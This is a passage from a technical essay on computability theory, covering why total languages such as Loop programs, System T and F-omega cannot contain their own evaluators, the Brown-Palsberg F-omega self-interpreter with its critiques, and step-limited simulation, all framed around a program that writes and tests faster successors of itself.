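p(x) = u(x, x) + 1

Like every program in L, p has a code, c. By the definition of p, p(c) = u(c, c) + 1. By the definition of u, u(c, c) is the output of program c on input c, which is p(c). So p(c) = p(c) + 1, which is impossible. L therefore doesn't contain u. (McBride calls the two functions "eval" and "evil", and gives the second the code 666.)

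The argument is called diagonal because of how p looks in a table of programs and inputs. Suppose the first four programs of L are these:

| Program | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: double the input | **0** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1: return 7 | 7 | **7** | 7 | 7 |
| 2: square the input | 0 | 1 | **4** | 9 |
| 3: add one to the input | 1 | 2 | 3 | **4** |

On inputs 0 to 3, p returns 1, 8, 5 and 5, one more than each number on the diagonal. It differs from program 0 on input 0, from program 1 on input 1, and so on down the table, so p cannot be any of the programs listed.

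In a universal language, the same definition causes no contradiction. On input c, p calls u to run p on c, which calls u to run p on c again, and so on forever, so neither side of the equation p(c) = p(c) + 1 has a value. When Church proposed in the 1930s that the lambda calculus can express every computable function, the logician Stephen Kleene tried to refute him with a diagonal argument. Kleene soon realised that the argument fails when some of the programs may never halt, and he became a supporter of the proposal.

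### The assumptions behind the theorem

Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, note that the proof works for any class of total computable functions that can express operations like adding one. Andrej Bauer gives a more general proof in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, where any operation that changes every value it receives can replace adding one. If programs answer only yes or no, for instance, p can swap the two answers. A language of tests that always halt therefore has no evaluator either. This matters for a self-improver because its check on a successor is such a test.

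The other assumptions are harder to notice:

- Programs are coded as numbers, and numbers are also what programs take as input.
- One evaluator handles every program in the language.
- The same x can fill both places in u(x, x), so that a program can receive its own code.

The theorem does not hold without the second assumption. Any single program in L is trivially its own evaluator. For any finite group of programs in L, L can also contain one evaluator that includes them all in its text and uses x to choose among them. The theorem excludes only an evaluator that also works for programs its author has never seen, such as a self-improver's future candidates.

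The first and third assumptions are connected. If codes are plain numbers, u(x, x) is always a legitimate expression, because x is a number in both places. If the data representing a program also carried the program's type, a type checker might reject u(x, x). Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg used this in 2016 to write a self-interpreter for F-omega. A commenter on Bauer's post pointed out that the assumption about codes usually goes unstated in statements like Harper's. The assumption is realistic, though, for a self-improver that stores its successors as text files.

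### A function that outgrows every Loop program

For Loop programs, we can find a missing function without coding programs as numbers at all, by using the bounding functions of Meyer and Ritchie, in which f₃(x) is a tower of x twos and each function repeats the one before it x times, starting from 1. Now let x choose both the function and its input:

g(x) = f_x(x)

The first values are g(0) = 1, g(1) = 2, g(2) = 4 and g(3) = 16. For g(4), we apply f₃ four times, starting from 1. This gives 2, then 4, then 65,536, and finally a tower of 65,536 twos.

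To show that g outgrows every Loop program, we bound the output of a program with k instructions and loops nested at most n deep, where n is at least 1. The program runs on a positive input x, with all other registers at 0. Each step raises the largest number in the registers by at most one, so the output is at most x plus the running time. By the Bounding Theorem, the running time is at most fₙ applied k times to x. Since fₙ at least doubles every positive number, applying it once more adds at least x, so the output is at most fₙ applied k + 1 times to x.

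Meyer and Ritchie state that fₙ₊₁(x) exceeds fₙ applied any fixed number of times, once x is large enough. When x is also at least n + 1, g(x) is at least as large as fₙ₊₁(x). So g(x) is larger than the program's output for all large enough x. This holds for every Loop program, so none of them computes g.

Yet each fₙ on its own has a Loop program, and it is easy to get from one to the next. If we have a program for fₙ that works on a register A, this one computes fₙ₊₁:

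```
A = 0
A = A + 1
LOOP X
  (the program for fₙ, applied to A)
END
X = A
```

Wrapping a text in these extra lines is simple, and a Loop program can do it x times. A single Loop program can therefore take x and write out the text of a program for f_x. To compute g(x), it would only have to run that text on x. If Loop programs could express an evaluator, they could do this too, and g would have a Loop program. But g has none, so this is a second proof that Loop programs cannot express an evaluator. It also shows that the difficulty lies in running the text, since a short program can write it.

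Losing g itself doesn't matter in practice, because no computer could ever write down g(4). Losing the evaluator is more serious. An evaluator would finish almost at once on a short program that adds two numbers, and most programs a self-improver would run are closer to this than to f₄. The evaluator is missing only because it would also have to work for programs that take absurdly long. A self-improver could run each candidate for a limited number of steps and give up on those that don't finish.

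### Stronger languages and their own gaps

System T can compute g the same way it computes the Ackermann function, by a recursion whose stages are functions. The logician Rózsa Péter defined a version of the Ackermann function by cases. If m is 0, A(m, n) is n + 1. If m is positive and n is 0, A(m, n) is A(m − 1, 1). If both are positive, A(m, n) is A(m − 1, r), where r is A(m, n − 1).

The computation always halts, because in every recursive call either m decreases, or m stays the same and n decreases. But the last case passes the result of one recursive call to another, which no recursor does directly. The blog post *The Ackermann-Péter Function in Gödel's T* (2023) derives a System T program from this definition in a few steps.

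Write A m for the function that takes n to A(m, n). For a fixed m, the last two cases define A (m + 1) by ordinary recursion on n, as long as A m is available. One could give this recursion its own name, B, and let A and B call each other, but System T doesn't allow that. B, however, uses m only to call A m, so it can receive the function A m as an argument f instead:

B f 0 = f 1

B f (n + 1) = f (B f n)

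B no longer mentions A. The remaining equations are A 0 n = n + 1 and A (m + 1) n = B (A m) n, which form a recursion on m alone. Both recursions now fit System T's recursor:

B = λf. λn. rec(n; f(s(z)); u.v. f(v))

A = λm. rec(m; λn. s(n); u.v. B v)

The recursor in B returns numbers, while the one in A returns functions. A(0, n) is the successor function n + 1, A(1, n) is n + 2, A(2, n) is 2n + 3, and A(3, n) is 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3. A(4, 2) is 2^65,536 − 3. Recursion that returns functions also produces the sequence of functions fₙ, and therefore g.

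System T can also run every Loop program. Given the text of a Loop program and an input, a System T program can count the instructions, k, and the depth of nesting, n. It can then apply fₙ k times to the input to get a number of steps that is certainly enough for the Loop program to finish, and simulate it for that many steps. A Loop program can do all of this except compute fₙ when n depends on the input.

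But System T has no evaluator for its own programs. The textbook chapter *System T of Higher-Order Recursion* proves this by the argument above and describes the result as an "inescapable trade-off" between termination and universality. Harper showed in 2008 that System F contains an evaluator for System T. Second-order arithmetic proves that the evaluator always halts, and by Girard's theorem System F can express every function with such a proof. Harper then challenged other researchers to write the evaluator explicitly, which he expected to be hard because the program would have to account for every termination proof that first-order arithmetic can express.

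System F in turn lacks an evaluator for itself. Saurin observes that the proof for System T uses only the fact that each term has exactly one normal form, so it carries over to System F unchanged. F-omega contains an evaluator for System F but not for itself.

McBride points out that any total language L can be extended to a larger total language that contains the evaluator for L. Adding the evaluator as a new basic operation is enough, so each step doesn't need a new calculus. The operation always halts because it runs only programs of L, and a checker can still recognise the programs of the larger language. However, the larger language lacks an evaluator for programs that use the new operation.

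### Every listable class misses a total function

The argument also applies to classes that nobody would call a programming language. A class of total functions is listable if one algorithm can enumerate programs for all its members and one evaluator can run them. The evaluator may lie outside the class. Let h(n) be the n-th function in the list. As Turner notes, the list cannot contain this function:

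d(n) = h(n)(n) + 1

This function differs from h(0) on input 0, from h(1) on input 1, and so on. It is total because every h(n) is total, and computable because we can find the n-th program and run it on n. Unlike the theorem about evaluators, this result requires no assumption about what the class can express, so it holds even for a class whose programs cannot add one.

Every total language with a decidable membership test is listable, because an algorithm can go through all texts in order of length and keep those that pass the test. So whichever such language a self-improver uses for its successors, the diagonal argument gives a total computable function that has no program in it. Adding that function to the class doesn't help, because the larger class is also listable and misses another function. The class of all total computable functions leaves none out, but it isn't listable.

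Harper's post recommends keeping proofs and programs separate. In NuPRL, a proof system Harper cites, programs are written in a language that allows endless loops, and the proof that a program halts is kept outside its code. Harper illustrates the advantage with the Collatz procedure, which starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. The program takes a few lines, but when Harper wrote, mathematicians had been trying for decades to prove that it always halts. Anyone can write and run it in a universal language, but in a total language its author would first need a proof that it halts.

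This freedom is limited for a self-improver that requires a guarantee. If p requires a proof in Peano arithmetic that q always halts, System T already has a program for every function that q could compute. Separate proofs let p choose among more programs for the same functions, and these may be faster or, as Harper argues in the same post, much shorter. Proofs in a stronger theory would allow more functions, but an algorithm could still list all the acceptable programs by going through every pair of a program and a proof and keeping those in which the proof is correct.

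The diagonal argument is a weak reason to prefer a universal language if the self-improver demands a proof that each successor halts, and a stronger one if it accepts some successors without proof. In the second case, the self-improver could use the diagonal function d or an evaluator, but it would risk accepting a program that never halts.

### Working on a program's text and running it

Most of what a self-improver does to its successor is work on a text. Once programs have codes, this work becomes arithmetic. *System T of Higher-Order Recursion* builds codes from prime numbers. Each basic symbol has a position in a list, which becomes the exponent of 2, and the codes of the symbol's parts become the exponents of 3, 5 and so on. If z has position 0 and s has position 1, the codes are:

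z: 2⁰ = 1

s(z): 2¹ × 3¹ = 6

s(s(z)): 2¹ × 3⁶ = 1,458

A Loop program can wrap any term in s by computing 2 × 3ⁿ, where n is the term's code, and can take the wrapped term apart again by factorising that number.

Kurt Gödel introduced the coding of formulas and proofs as numbers in 1931. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used primitive recursion to define a long series of operations on formulas, ending with a test of whether one number codes a correct proof of the formula coded by another. The test only has to compare each line of the proof with the axioms and the earlier lines. Determining whether a formula has any proof at all, however, involves a search with no limit.

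Saurin's version of the diagonal function shows which part of it a total language cannot express. Saurin splits it into four operations:

1. Turn the number n into the code of the numeral for n.
2. Combine this with program n to get the code of the term "program n applied to n".
3. Evaluate that term.
4. Turn the code of the resulting numeral back into a number.

The final step adds one. Every step except the third, evaluation, only rearranges symbols, and System T can express each of the others. Since System T cannot express the whole function, it must be unable to express evaluation.

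Suppose p is the sorting program, written in System T, and is to replace itself with a faster successor q in the same language.

| Step | What p does | Does p run q? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Loads its own text | No |
| 2. Rewrite | Replaces the sorting routine with a new one | No |
| 3. Check membership | Parses and type-checks q | No |
| 4. Check correctness | Checks a proof that q sorts every list | No |
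| 5. Compile | Translates q into machine code | No |
| 6. Test | Runs q on sample lists and counts its steps | Yes |
| 7. Hand over | Outputs the machine code and halts | No |

The theorem affects only step 6, although steps 4 and 5 need care. In step 4, p must already have the proof or search for one within a limit. In step 5, compilers often do part of a program's work in advance, such as replacing 2 + 3 with 5. This is fine for particular operations, but a compiler that evaluated every expression that takes no inputs would be an evaluator.

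Step 3 is safe in System T, but not in every total language. In Coq, types can contain programs, so the checker sometimes has to run a program to tell whether two types are the same. For instance, it accepts a certain short proof that f(n) = true only if f(n) evaluates to true. A complete checker could therefore evaluate any program that returns true or false. If Coq could express such a checker as a function that provably halts, the version of the diagonal argument that swaps yes and no would produce a contradiction. So a self-improver in a language like this couldn't contain a complete checker for its successors.

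Step 7 is safe because p outputs q and halts without running it. The computer then starts q, so p can replace itself with q even if it can't simulate q.

The same method works for testing. Instead of running q, p can write a test program t that contains the text of q, the sample lists and code to count steps. Since q is part of t rather than data that t receives, t needs no evaluator, and it belongs to System T because q does. p outputs t and halts. A simple launcher outside the language then runs t and restarts p with the results. Each of these runs halts, but the launcher isn't guaranteed to, and it might start new rounds of tests forever. This method is also clumsy if p has to try thousands of candidates and use each result to choose the next, because p must stop and restart for every test.

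Alternatively, p could be written in a stronger language than its successors. If p is written in System F and q in System T, p can contain an evaluator for every candidate, including q. But if q has to test its own successors in the same way, they must be written in an even weaker language, such as Loop programs, so each generation can express less than the one before.

These are inconveniences for a sorting program, which doesn't need an evaluator, but the loss is more serious for a self-improver whose job is to run other programs. Suppose p is an interpreter that runs any System T program its users submit. No System T program can do this, so if p had to write its successor in System T, the successor couldn't do p's job.

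## Can a language in which every program halts interpret itself?

In 2004 Turner wrote that no total language, meaning one in which every program halts, can express its own interpreter. This was the usual view until Brown and Palsberg (2016), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, presented an interpreter for F-omega, a total language, written in F-omega itself. They call the belief that no such interpreter can exist the "normalization barrier".

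The diagonal theorem is still correct, but it applies to interpreters that read programs as numbers, and Brown and Palsberg's interpreter reads them in a different form. So whether a total language can interpret itself depends on how it represents programs as data and on what the interpreter has to return.

### Recovering, evaluating and reducing a program

In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, a talk about the paper of the same name, Érdi (2015) distinguishes two tasks called interpretation. The example is a language that has numbers, addition and text, and represents its programs as text. The program 3 + 5 has the result 8, and the texts "3 + 5" and "8" represent the program and its result.

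A quoter maps each program to its representation, so it maps 3 + 5 to "3 + 5". A self-recognizer does the reverse, mapping "3 + 5" to the program 3 + 5, which the computer then evaluates. A self-evaluator instead maps "3 + 5" to "8", the representation of the result.

A self-reducer is like a self-evaluator, but it always returns the representation of the fully reduced program. Many languages treat a function such as λx. 3 + 5 as a finished result because it has not been applied to an argument, so an evaluator may leave it unchanged. A reducer simplifies the function's body and returns the representation of λx. 8.

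A self-recognizer is enough if a self-improver p only has to test its successor q on sample inputs. To use results in a new program, for example by replacing 3 + 5 with 8 in q's text, p needs an evaluator or a reducer.

Running a self-recognizer and quoting its output doesn't give an evaluator within these calculi, because something outside the language has to do the quoting. A function in the language that receives 3 + 5 can't tell it apart from 8, since evaluating an argument early must not change the answer. It would therefore have to return the same representation for both, while a quoter has to return different ones. In *A Study In Meta*, a master's thesis on self-interpreters, Verkleij (2021) proves that no calculus extending the simply typed lambda calculus can define a quoter.

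### Typed interpreters before 2016

In a typed language, an interpreter must itself have a type. This is awkward if a number can represent a program of any type, because the interpreter would have to return a number for one input and a function for another. One solution is to let the type of a representation depend on the type of the program. If a program has type t, its representation has type Exp t, and the self-recognizer, usually called unquote, has this type:

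∀t. Exp t → t

John Reynolds asked in 1972 whether typed languages allow interpreters written in themselves. Pfenning and Lee answered "Almost" in *LEAP* (1989). They couldn't encode the data type of programs in System F, although they had no proof that this was impossible. A list of numbers contains only shorter lists of numbers, so one type covers all its parts. But a program of type B may apply a function of type A → B to an argument of type A, and A can be any type.

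Pfenning and Lee could encode System F one level up, in a language whose terms can take functions from types to types as arguments. That language can interpret System F, but to interpret that language they needed the next one up, and so on. F-omega combines all these levels. To interpret the whole of F-omega at once, they needed definitions that work for every kind. (Kinds classify types as types classify terms. For example, nat has the kind Type, and "list of" has the kind Type → Type.) F-omega doesn't have such definitions, so they added them. The enlarged language could interpret F-omega but not all of itself.

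Pfenning and Lee (1991), in *Metacircularity in the polymorphic λ-calculus*, concluded that typed self-representation for System F "seems to be impossible". In 2009 Tillmann Rendel, Klaus Ostermann and Christian Hofer built the first typed self-recognizer, in a language where the type of all types is itself a type. That rule collapses the levels of types into one, but it allows computations that never halt. They conjectured that without this rule, each new form of polymorphism would need a further form to represent it.

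Barry Jay and Jens Palsberg avoided the rule in 2011 with a calculus whose programs can take other programs apart by pattern matching. It had both a self-recognizer and an interpreter that carries out the program's steps, and needed only the types of System F. But it allowed general recursion, so its programs could run forever. Brown and Palsberg then refuted the conjecture of Rendel and colleagues in *Self-Representation in Girard's System U* (2015). System U extends F-omega with polymorphism over kinds, and it can represent its own programs without further extension. Type checking in System U is decidable, but not all its programs halt. Every typed language then known to interpret itself therefore allowed programs that never halt, so a self-improver looking for a halting guarantee would have to reject them all.

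### The self-interpreter for F-omega

Brown and Palsberg's 2016 paper places two conditions on the quoter:

- It must be injective, so that different programs have different representations.
- Its output must be in normal form, so that a representation contains no unfinished computation.

Torben Mogensen's *Efficient Self-Interpretation in Lambda Calculus* (1992) used the same conditions for the untyped calculus. Both conditions rule out trivial solutions. Without the first, the quoter could represent every program by its normal form, so 3 + 5 and 8 would have the same representation. Without the second, every program could serve as its own representation, and unquote could be the identity function.

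The paper begins with a simple quoter that meets both conditions. Its idea is to put a marker in front of every function that the program applies, so that the application can't take place. Let I stand for the type ∀α. α → α, and let id be the polymorphic identity function, Λα. λx:α. x, which has type I. Consider this program:

e = (λx:I. x) id

It applies the identity function on I to id, and one step of computation reduces it to id. Write ⌜e⌝ for its representation. The quoter puts a variable m in front of the applied function, gives m the type of that function, and then makes m an argument of the whole term:

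⌜e⌝ = λm:I. m (I → I) (λx:I. x) id

Since m is a variable, nothing determines what it does with its arguments, so the computation can't proceed and the representation is in normal form. It also differs from the representation of id, λm:I. id, because id contains no applications to mark.

In this scheme Exp t is the type I → t. To recover the program, unquote supplies id as the marker:

unquote = Λt. λq:Exp t. q id

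Applied to ⌜e⌝, it works as follows:

unquote I ⌜e⌝

→ ⌜e⌝ id

→ id (I → I) (λx:I. x) id

→ (λx:I. x) id

The last line is e. In the step before it, id receives the function λx:I. x and returns it unchanged, which removes the marker. The computer can now reduce e to id in the ordinary way. Longer programs have more markers, and unquote removes all of them by the same substitution.

This method also works in System F, despite what Pfenning and Lee concluded in 1991. They wanted a representation that other programs could examine and manipulate, which the marked term doesn't allow.

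### Why the diagonal argument fails here

The diagonal argument for numbers uses the program p(x) = u(x, x) + 1. A lambda calculus need not have numbers, so Brown and Palsberg replace "+ 1" with an extra λy at the front:

d = λx. λy. (unquote x) x

No number equals itself plus one, and likewise no term equals itself with an extra λy in front, since the second term is longer. Applying d to its own representation gives:

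d ⌜d⌝ → λy. (unquote ⌜d⌝) ⌜d⌝ → λy. d ⌜d⌝

If d ⌜d⌝ had a normal form v, then v would be the same term as λy. v, which is impossible. But the calculus guarantees a normal form only for terms that pass the type checker.

For (unquote x) x to have a type, x must have a type Exp t. The term unquote x then has type t, and since it takes x as an argument, t must be a function type that starts with Exp t:

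t = Exp t → s

This is impossible for the same reason that x x has no type in the simply typed calculus.

F-omega allows some self-application through polymorphism, so this equation doesn't rule out every way of giving d a type. But F-omega is strongly normalizing, so if d ⌜d⌝ had a type, it would have a normal form, and the contradiction would follow. Since unquote exists, d ⌜d⌝ can't have a type.

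### Four other operations

A program that receives ⌜e⌝ in the simple scheme can do little with it except run e. The only function it can supply as the marker is the identity, because every term of type I reduces to id. A self-improver also needs to examine and change its successor, so it needs a representation that supports those operations too.

The main construction in Brown and Palsberg's paper provides one. In place of a single marker, it uses four unknown functions, one each for function abstraction, application, type abstraction and type application. The program that receives the representation decides what these functions do. If we leave out the types, e becomes:

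app (abs (λx. x)) (tabs (abs (λx. x)))

To recover e, the receiver chooses an app that applies its first argument to its second, and an abs and a tabs that return their arguments unchanged. To measure the size of e, it chooses functions that add up numbers. Suppose every variable, abstraction and application counts as one. Then abs (λx. x) has size 2, tabs adds one to give 3, and app adds one to the total of its two parts, so the size of e is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6.

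The receiver also chooses F, a function from types to types that determines the type of each result. For unquote, F leaves every type unchanged. For size, F turns every type into nat, so app takes two numbers and returns a number.

Besides unquote, Brown and Palsberg program four operations:

- isAbs tests whether a program is an abstraction.
- isNF tests whether a program is in normal form.
- size measures a program.
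- A transformation into continuation-passing style rewrites a program so that its functions pass their results to another function instead of returning them.

The second operation returns "false" for ⌜e⌝ and "true" for ⌜id⌝, although no function that received e and id directly could tell them apart. The last operation changes the whole structure of a program, and some compilers use it as an intermediate step.

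This richer representation needs no polymorphism over kinds, which Pfenning and Lee had to add. Type abstraction is the difficult case. If F turns every type into nat, the size of a program like Λα. M no longer depends on α, but the calculation still produces a function that must be applied to a type of the right kind before it returns a number. No F-omega program can pick a suitable type for every kind. The quoter works outside F-omega and has access to the kind in each case, so it attaches a small function to each type abstraction that supplies the missing type.

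### Bauer's trivial self-interpreter

In January 2016 Andrej Bauer replied that the two conditions on the quoter are too weak. They allow a self-interpreter for almost any total language that can encode numbers and pairs, including System T. Bauer's quoter represents a program by a pair:

⌜e⌝ = (the code number of e, the normal form of e)

The representation of 3 + 5 is a pair containing the code number of "3 + 5" and the result, 8. The quoter is injective because different programs have different code numbers. Both parts of the pair are in normal form. The interpreter returns the second part without using the code number, because the quoter has already run the program. Brown and Palsberg's conditions permit this because they place no limit on what the quoter may compute.

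This interpreter returns 8 where a strict self-recognizer would return 3 + 5. Verkleij calls it a weak self-recognizer, meaning it may return any term equal in value to the original program. The difference does not affect the answers in tests of a successor.

Bauer regarded the construction as an abuse of the definition. Brown and Palsberg's interpreter has good structural properties that the construction lacks, and Bauer asked whether anyone could define them. Pfenning and Lee had called such properties "reflexivity" in 1989 and asked, for example, how simply a language can interpret itself and how much of the work the interpreter can leave to the language it runs in. But they gave only informal criteria. Verkleij proposed that programs should be able to define functions on representations by cases, with one rule each for variables, applications and abstractions.

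In a comment on Bauer's post, András Kovács pointed out another weakness. Nothing ties the two parts of the pair together, so the code of "3 + 5" paired with 9 has the right type but represents no program. A self-improver p that edits the code number of q would also have to find the normal form of the edited program, and no System T program can do that from the code number alone for every q.

Another commenter objected that Bauer's view of interpreters was too narrow because it would exclude all interpreters in the "finally tagless" style, where a program consists of calls to functions such as app and abs, and the interpreter supplies definitions for them. The commenter argued that such an interpreter behaves just like any other in use. This is a reasonable defence of Brown and Palsberg's method. If p is testing how q sorts a thousand lists, it doesn't matter whether the interpreter carries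 out each step itself or relies on F-omega to do so. In the same discussion, Dan Doel suggested that people who think self-interpreters are impossible usually have self-reducers in mind.

### Codes that all have the same type

Bauer also proved a version of the barrier that these methods can't avoid. Suppose every program is represented by a code of one type, ν, and each type σ has an interpreter that takes the code of a program of type σ and returns that program. Then every function f from a type τ to itself has a fixed point, which is a value that f leaves unchanged.

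To find it, let u be the interpreter for programs of type ν → τ, and let n be the code of this program:

λx:ν. f (u x x)

Since u n recovers the program, applying it to n gives:

u n n = f (u n n)

So u n n is a fixed point of f. If f adds one to a number, u n n is a number equal to its own successor, but System T has no such number. The proof doesn't depend on codes being numbers, so it also applies to text or syntax trees, as long as all programs share one type of code. Verkleij extends it from System T to every strongly normalizing typed calculus that includes the simply typed lambda calculus. F-omega is one of these, so Brown and Palsberg's interpreter is possible only because its type of codes, Exp t, varies with t.

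Verkleij reports that Bauer then proved a minimum complexity for the type of a representation. The type nat has level 0, and the level of A → B is either one more than the level of A or the level of B, whichever is larger. Functions from numbers to numbers therefore have level 1, and functions that take such functions as input have at least level 2. In System T, a program's representation must have at least the level of the program's own type, so numbers can't represent even the functions from numbers to numbers. Bauer's pairs satisfy the requirement because their second part has the type of the program.

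### Self-evaluators

*Typed Self-Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions* (Brown and Palsberg, 2017) describes the first calculus with a polymorphically typed self-evaluator. Evaluating a program from its representation is harder than recovering it. For an application, the evaluator has to find the function's body, substitute the argument into it, and prove to the type checker that the argument has the type the body expects. Brown and Palsberg solve this by including proofs of type equality in the representations, and they extend F-omega with recursive types and functions that examine the structure of a type.

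Type checking is still decidable in the extended calculus, but programs are no longer guaranteed to halt, because its recursive types include ones like Turner's "silly" that allow endless loops. So this self-evaluator doesn't help a self-improver that needs a total language. The paper left open whether a strongly normalizing calculus can have a self-evaluator.

Verkleij answered yes in 2021, with a construction much like Bauer's. It starts with any representation of programs and defines a new one, which pairs the old representation of a program with the old representation of its normal form. For 3 + 5, the pair is ("3 + 5", "8"). The evaluator copies the second part into both positions and returns ("8", "8"), which is the new representation of 8. Since every program has a normal form, a quoter can always compute the pair.

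Verkleij concluded that either the definition of a self-evaluator is faulty or we learn little about a calculus from the fact that it has one. Adding requirements to the definition doesn't easily help. If the evaluator must be able to carry out single steps, the quoter can store the result of every step. If the evaluator must also choose the order of the steps, the quoter can store a tree of all possible orders, which is finite because no order of steps goes on forever.

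*A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose* (Greg Brown, 2024) gives an even simpler example. If the quoter represents each program by the code of its normal form, the identity function is a self-reducer. This quoter isn't injective, but Brown's definition doesn't require it to be. Brown nevertheless writes that no self-reducers exist yet for strongly normalizing languages, evidently not counting constructions of this kind. With ordinary codes, Bauer's theorem excludes a self-reducer for System T. Brown's reducer for System T takes a limit on the number of steps as an extra input.

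### Programs that arrive as text

Ding and Zhang argued in 2024 that real interpreters work differently from Brown and Palsberg's. An interpreter such as GHCi, for Haskell, receives a program as text, checks its types itself, and returns either a result or an error message. Brown and Palsberg's unquote never receives a program with a type error, because something else has already checked and quoted its input. Ding and Zhang proved that F-omega can't express an interpreter that works like GHCi if it can also express one simple operation on program texts.

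F-omega has no built-in text, so they encode texts as numbers and numbers as terms of this type:

T = ∀α. (α → α) → α → α

The number n is the term that applies a given function n times. Every program now has a code of type T, including programs that contain type errors. The interpreter, interp, takes a code and returns a code. If the coded program has a type, interp returns the code of its normal form. Otherwise, it returns a special error value.

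The extra operation is called apply. It takes the code of a program e and a number x, and returns the code of the program "e applied to x". In terms of text, it writes the number after the program. With interp and apply, we can define a diagonal program:

p = λx:T. λy:τ. interp (apply x x)

Here τ can be any type. The type checker accepts p because both uses of x have type T, which is the type apply requires. An error could arise only in the program whose code apply produces, and interp can handle errors.

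Let c be the code of p. The program p c has a type, since p accepts any term of type T. Applying p to c gives:

p c = λy:τ. interp (apply c c)

= λy:τ. interp (the code of "p c")

= λy:τ. (the code of the normal form of p c)

Let v be the normal form of p c, and let k be the code of v. By the last line, v is the term λy:τ. k, so v contains its own code. With ordinary codes, such as those built from powers of primes, the code of a term is larger than any number that appears in it. So k would have to be larger than itself, which is impossible. Therefore F-omega can't express both interp and apply.

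Ding and Zhang treat apply as a natural companion of an interpreter, but they would prefer a definition that needs only interp. With ordinary codes, they can safely assume that apply is available, because it only rearranges symbols, as three of the four steps in Saurin's version of the diagonal function do. F-omega can express apply, so it must lack interp.

The assumption is necessary, however, because it excludes codes that already contain the program's normal form. Suppose a program's code packs two ordinary codes into one number, one for the program and one for its normal form. F-omega can then easily express an interpreter for well-typed programs, which only has to copy the second code into both places, as in Verkleij's construction. But F-omega can't express apply for these codes, because apply would have to evaluate "e applied to x" to find its normal form. A self-improver that writes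 new programs by combining old ones needs something like apply, so it can't use such codes to avoid the barrier.

These results also show that F-omega can't convert the text of every program into the typed representation its self-interpreter needs. Suppose F-omega had a function, parse, that took the text of any program from numbers to numbers and returned its typed representation. Then unquote (parse x) y would run program x on input y. The diagonal theorem rules out such an evaluator, so parse can't exist in F-omega. An F-omega program can still translate the text of e into the text of ⌜e⌝, but something outside F-omega has to turn that text into a term before unquote can run it.

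A self-improver could partly avoid this by building its candidates from typed representations instead of text. In the simple scheme with markers, this function joins a quoted function f, of type Exp (A → B), to a quoted argument a, of type Exp A:

join f a = λm:I. m (A → B) (f m) (a m)

The result represents the application and has type Exp B. If p starts with the quoted parts of several sorting programs, it can combine them in many ways, run each combination with unquote and compare the answers, all in one F-omega program that halts. If it also keeps the text of each part, it can output the text of the best combination as its successor. But by the diagonal argument, no F-omega program can generate a sequence of quoted functions that covers every F-omega function from numbers to numbers.

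The answers for each combination of representation and output are these:

| Representation | Output | Language | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers or text, with one type for all programs | The program | Any strongly normalizing calculus that includes the simply typed one | No |
| Text, with type checking inside the interpreter | Text of the normal form, or an error | F-omega, with ordinary codes | No |
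| Typed, with markers on applications | The program | System F, F-omega | Yes |
| Typed, with a function for each kind of program part | The program, its size or a transformed program | F-omega | Yes |
| A code number paired with the normal form | The normal form | System T | Yes, but the quoter runs the program |
| A typed representation paired with that of the normal form | A representation of the normal form | Strongly normalizing calculi with pairs | Yes, but the quoter runs the program |
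| Typed, with proofs that types are equal | A representation of the result | F-omega with recursive types and functions that examine types | Yes, but programs may never halt |
| Typed, with no stored results | A representation of the normal form | A strongly normalizing calculus | Open |

A self-improver that reads its successor from a source file, type-checks it and evaluates it belongs in the row for text with type checking inside the interpreter. If the self-improver and all its successors are written in F-omega, it can't do this for every successor it might receive.

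## Running successors step by step under a limit

An F-omega program can't evaluate every F-omega program, but it can run any of them for a limited number of steps. Even a Loop program can do this, for programs in any language, including a universal one. Programmers often call this limit fuel. With fuel, a self-improver can test a successor without a full interpreter, as long as it decides in advance how many steps to allow.

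### Simulating a fixed number of steps

A single number can code the state of a running program, which consists of the numbers in its registers and the position of its next instruction. For a program with registers X and Y, we can use 2ⁱ × 3ˣ × 5ʸ, where i is the position of the next instruction and x and y are the numbers in the registers. Suppose the program is about to run instruction 1, which is X = X + 1, while X contains 2 and Y contains 0. The code for this state is 2¹ × 3² × 5⁰ = 18, and one step later it is 2² × 3³ × 5⁰ = 108.

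To find the next state, a simulator factorises the current one, looks up instruction i in the program's text and changes the exponents. Loops with a fixed number of passes are enough for all of this. A Loop program can therefore run program e on input x for t steps, where register T contains t:

```
S = (the starting state of program e on input x)
LOOP T
  (replace S with the next state, or keep S if e has halted)
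END
(return the answer plus 1 if e has halted, and 0 if it has not)
```

Adding 1 to the answer distinguishes an answer of 0 from an unfinished run.

Kleene's T predicate expresses the same idea. T(e, x, t) holds if the number t codes a complete record of program e's computation on x, from the starting state to the last. Checking a record only requires comparing each state with the one before it, so T is primitive recursive, and so is the function U that reads the answer from the record. Kleene showed that every computable function can be computed by trying t = 0, 1, 2 and so on until T(e, x, t) holds, then applying U. Everything except this search is primitive recursive.

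With a limit, the diagonal argument no longer leads to a contradiction. Write b(e, x, t) for the function that the program above computes, and let h be any function that a total language L can compute. If L can also express b, it contains this program:

d(x) = b(x, x, h(x))

Let c be the code of d. If d finished on input c within h(c) steps and returned y, then b would return y + 1, so d(c) would equal both y and y + 1. Therefore d doesn't finish on c within h(c) steps, and d(c) is 0. This means only that h(c) was too small. Since h could be any function in L, no program in L can compute a large enough step limit for every program in L.

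A self-improving program can use its current method's running time as the limit when testing for faster successors. Suppose a program p sorts a list in t steps. It can then run a candidate on the same list for at most t steps. If the candidate hasn't finished by then, it isn't faster on that list, whether or not it would eventually finish.

Fuel also improves the filter of Melo and colleagues, which uses p's old sorting routine if the new one fails a check. With fuel, p no longer has to prove that the new routine halts. The filter sets the new routine's fuel by the length of the list, and switches to the old routine if the fuel runs out. The combined program always halts and sorts every list correctly, even if the new routine comes from a universal language and loops forever on some lists. On those lists, the program wastes the time it gave the new routine.

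### The cost in running time

Constable and Borodin proved in 1972 that if a program in a universal language always finishes within a limit that a total language of this kind can compute, then some program in the total language computes the same function and takes at most a constant factor longer. The constant depends on the program but not on the input.

The flag construction of Meyer and Ritchie shows where such a factor could come from. For a program with k instructions, each pass through the big loop checks k flags to carry out at least one step, so a pass takes time roughly proportional to k. But the construction must first compute the number of passes, which may take much longer than running the original program. It also keeps making passes after the original program has finished.

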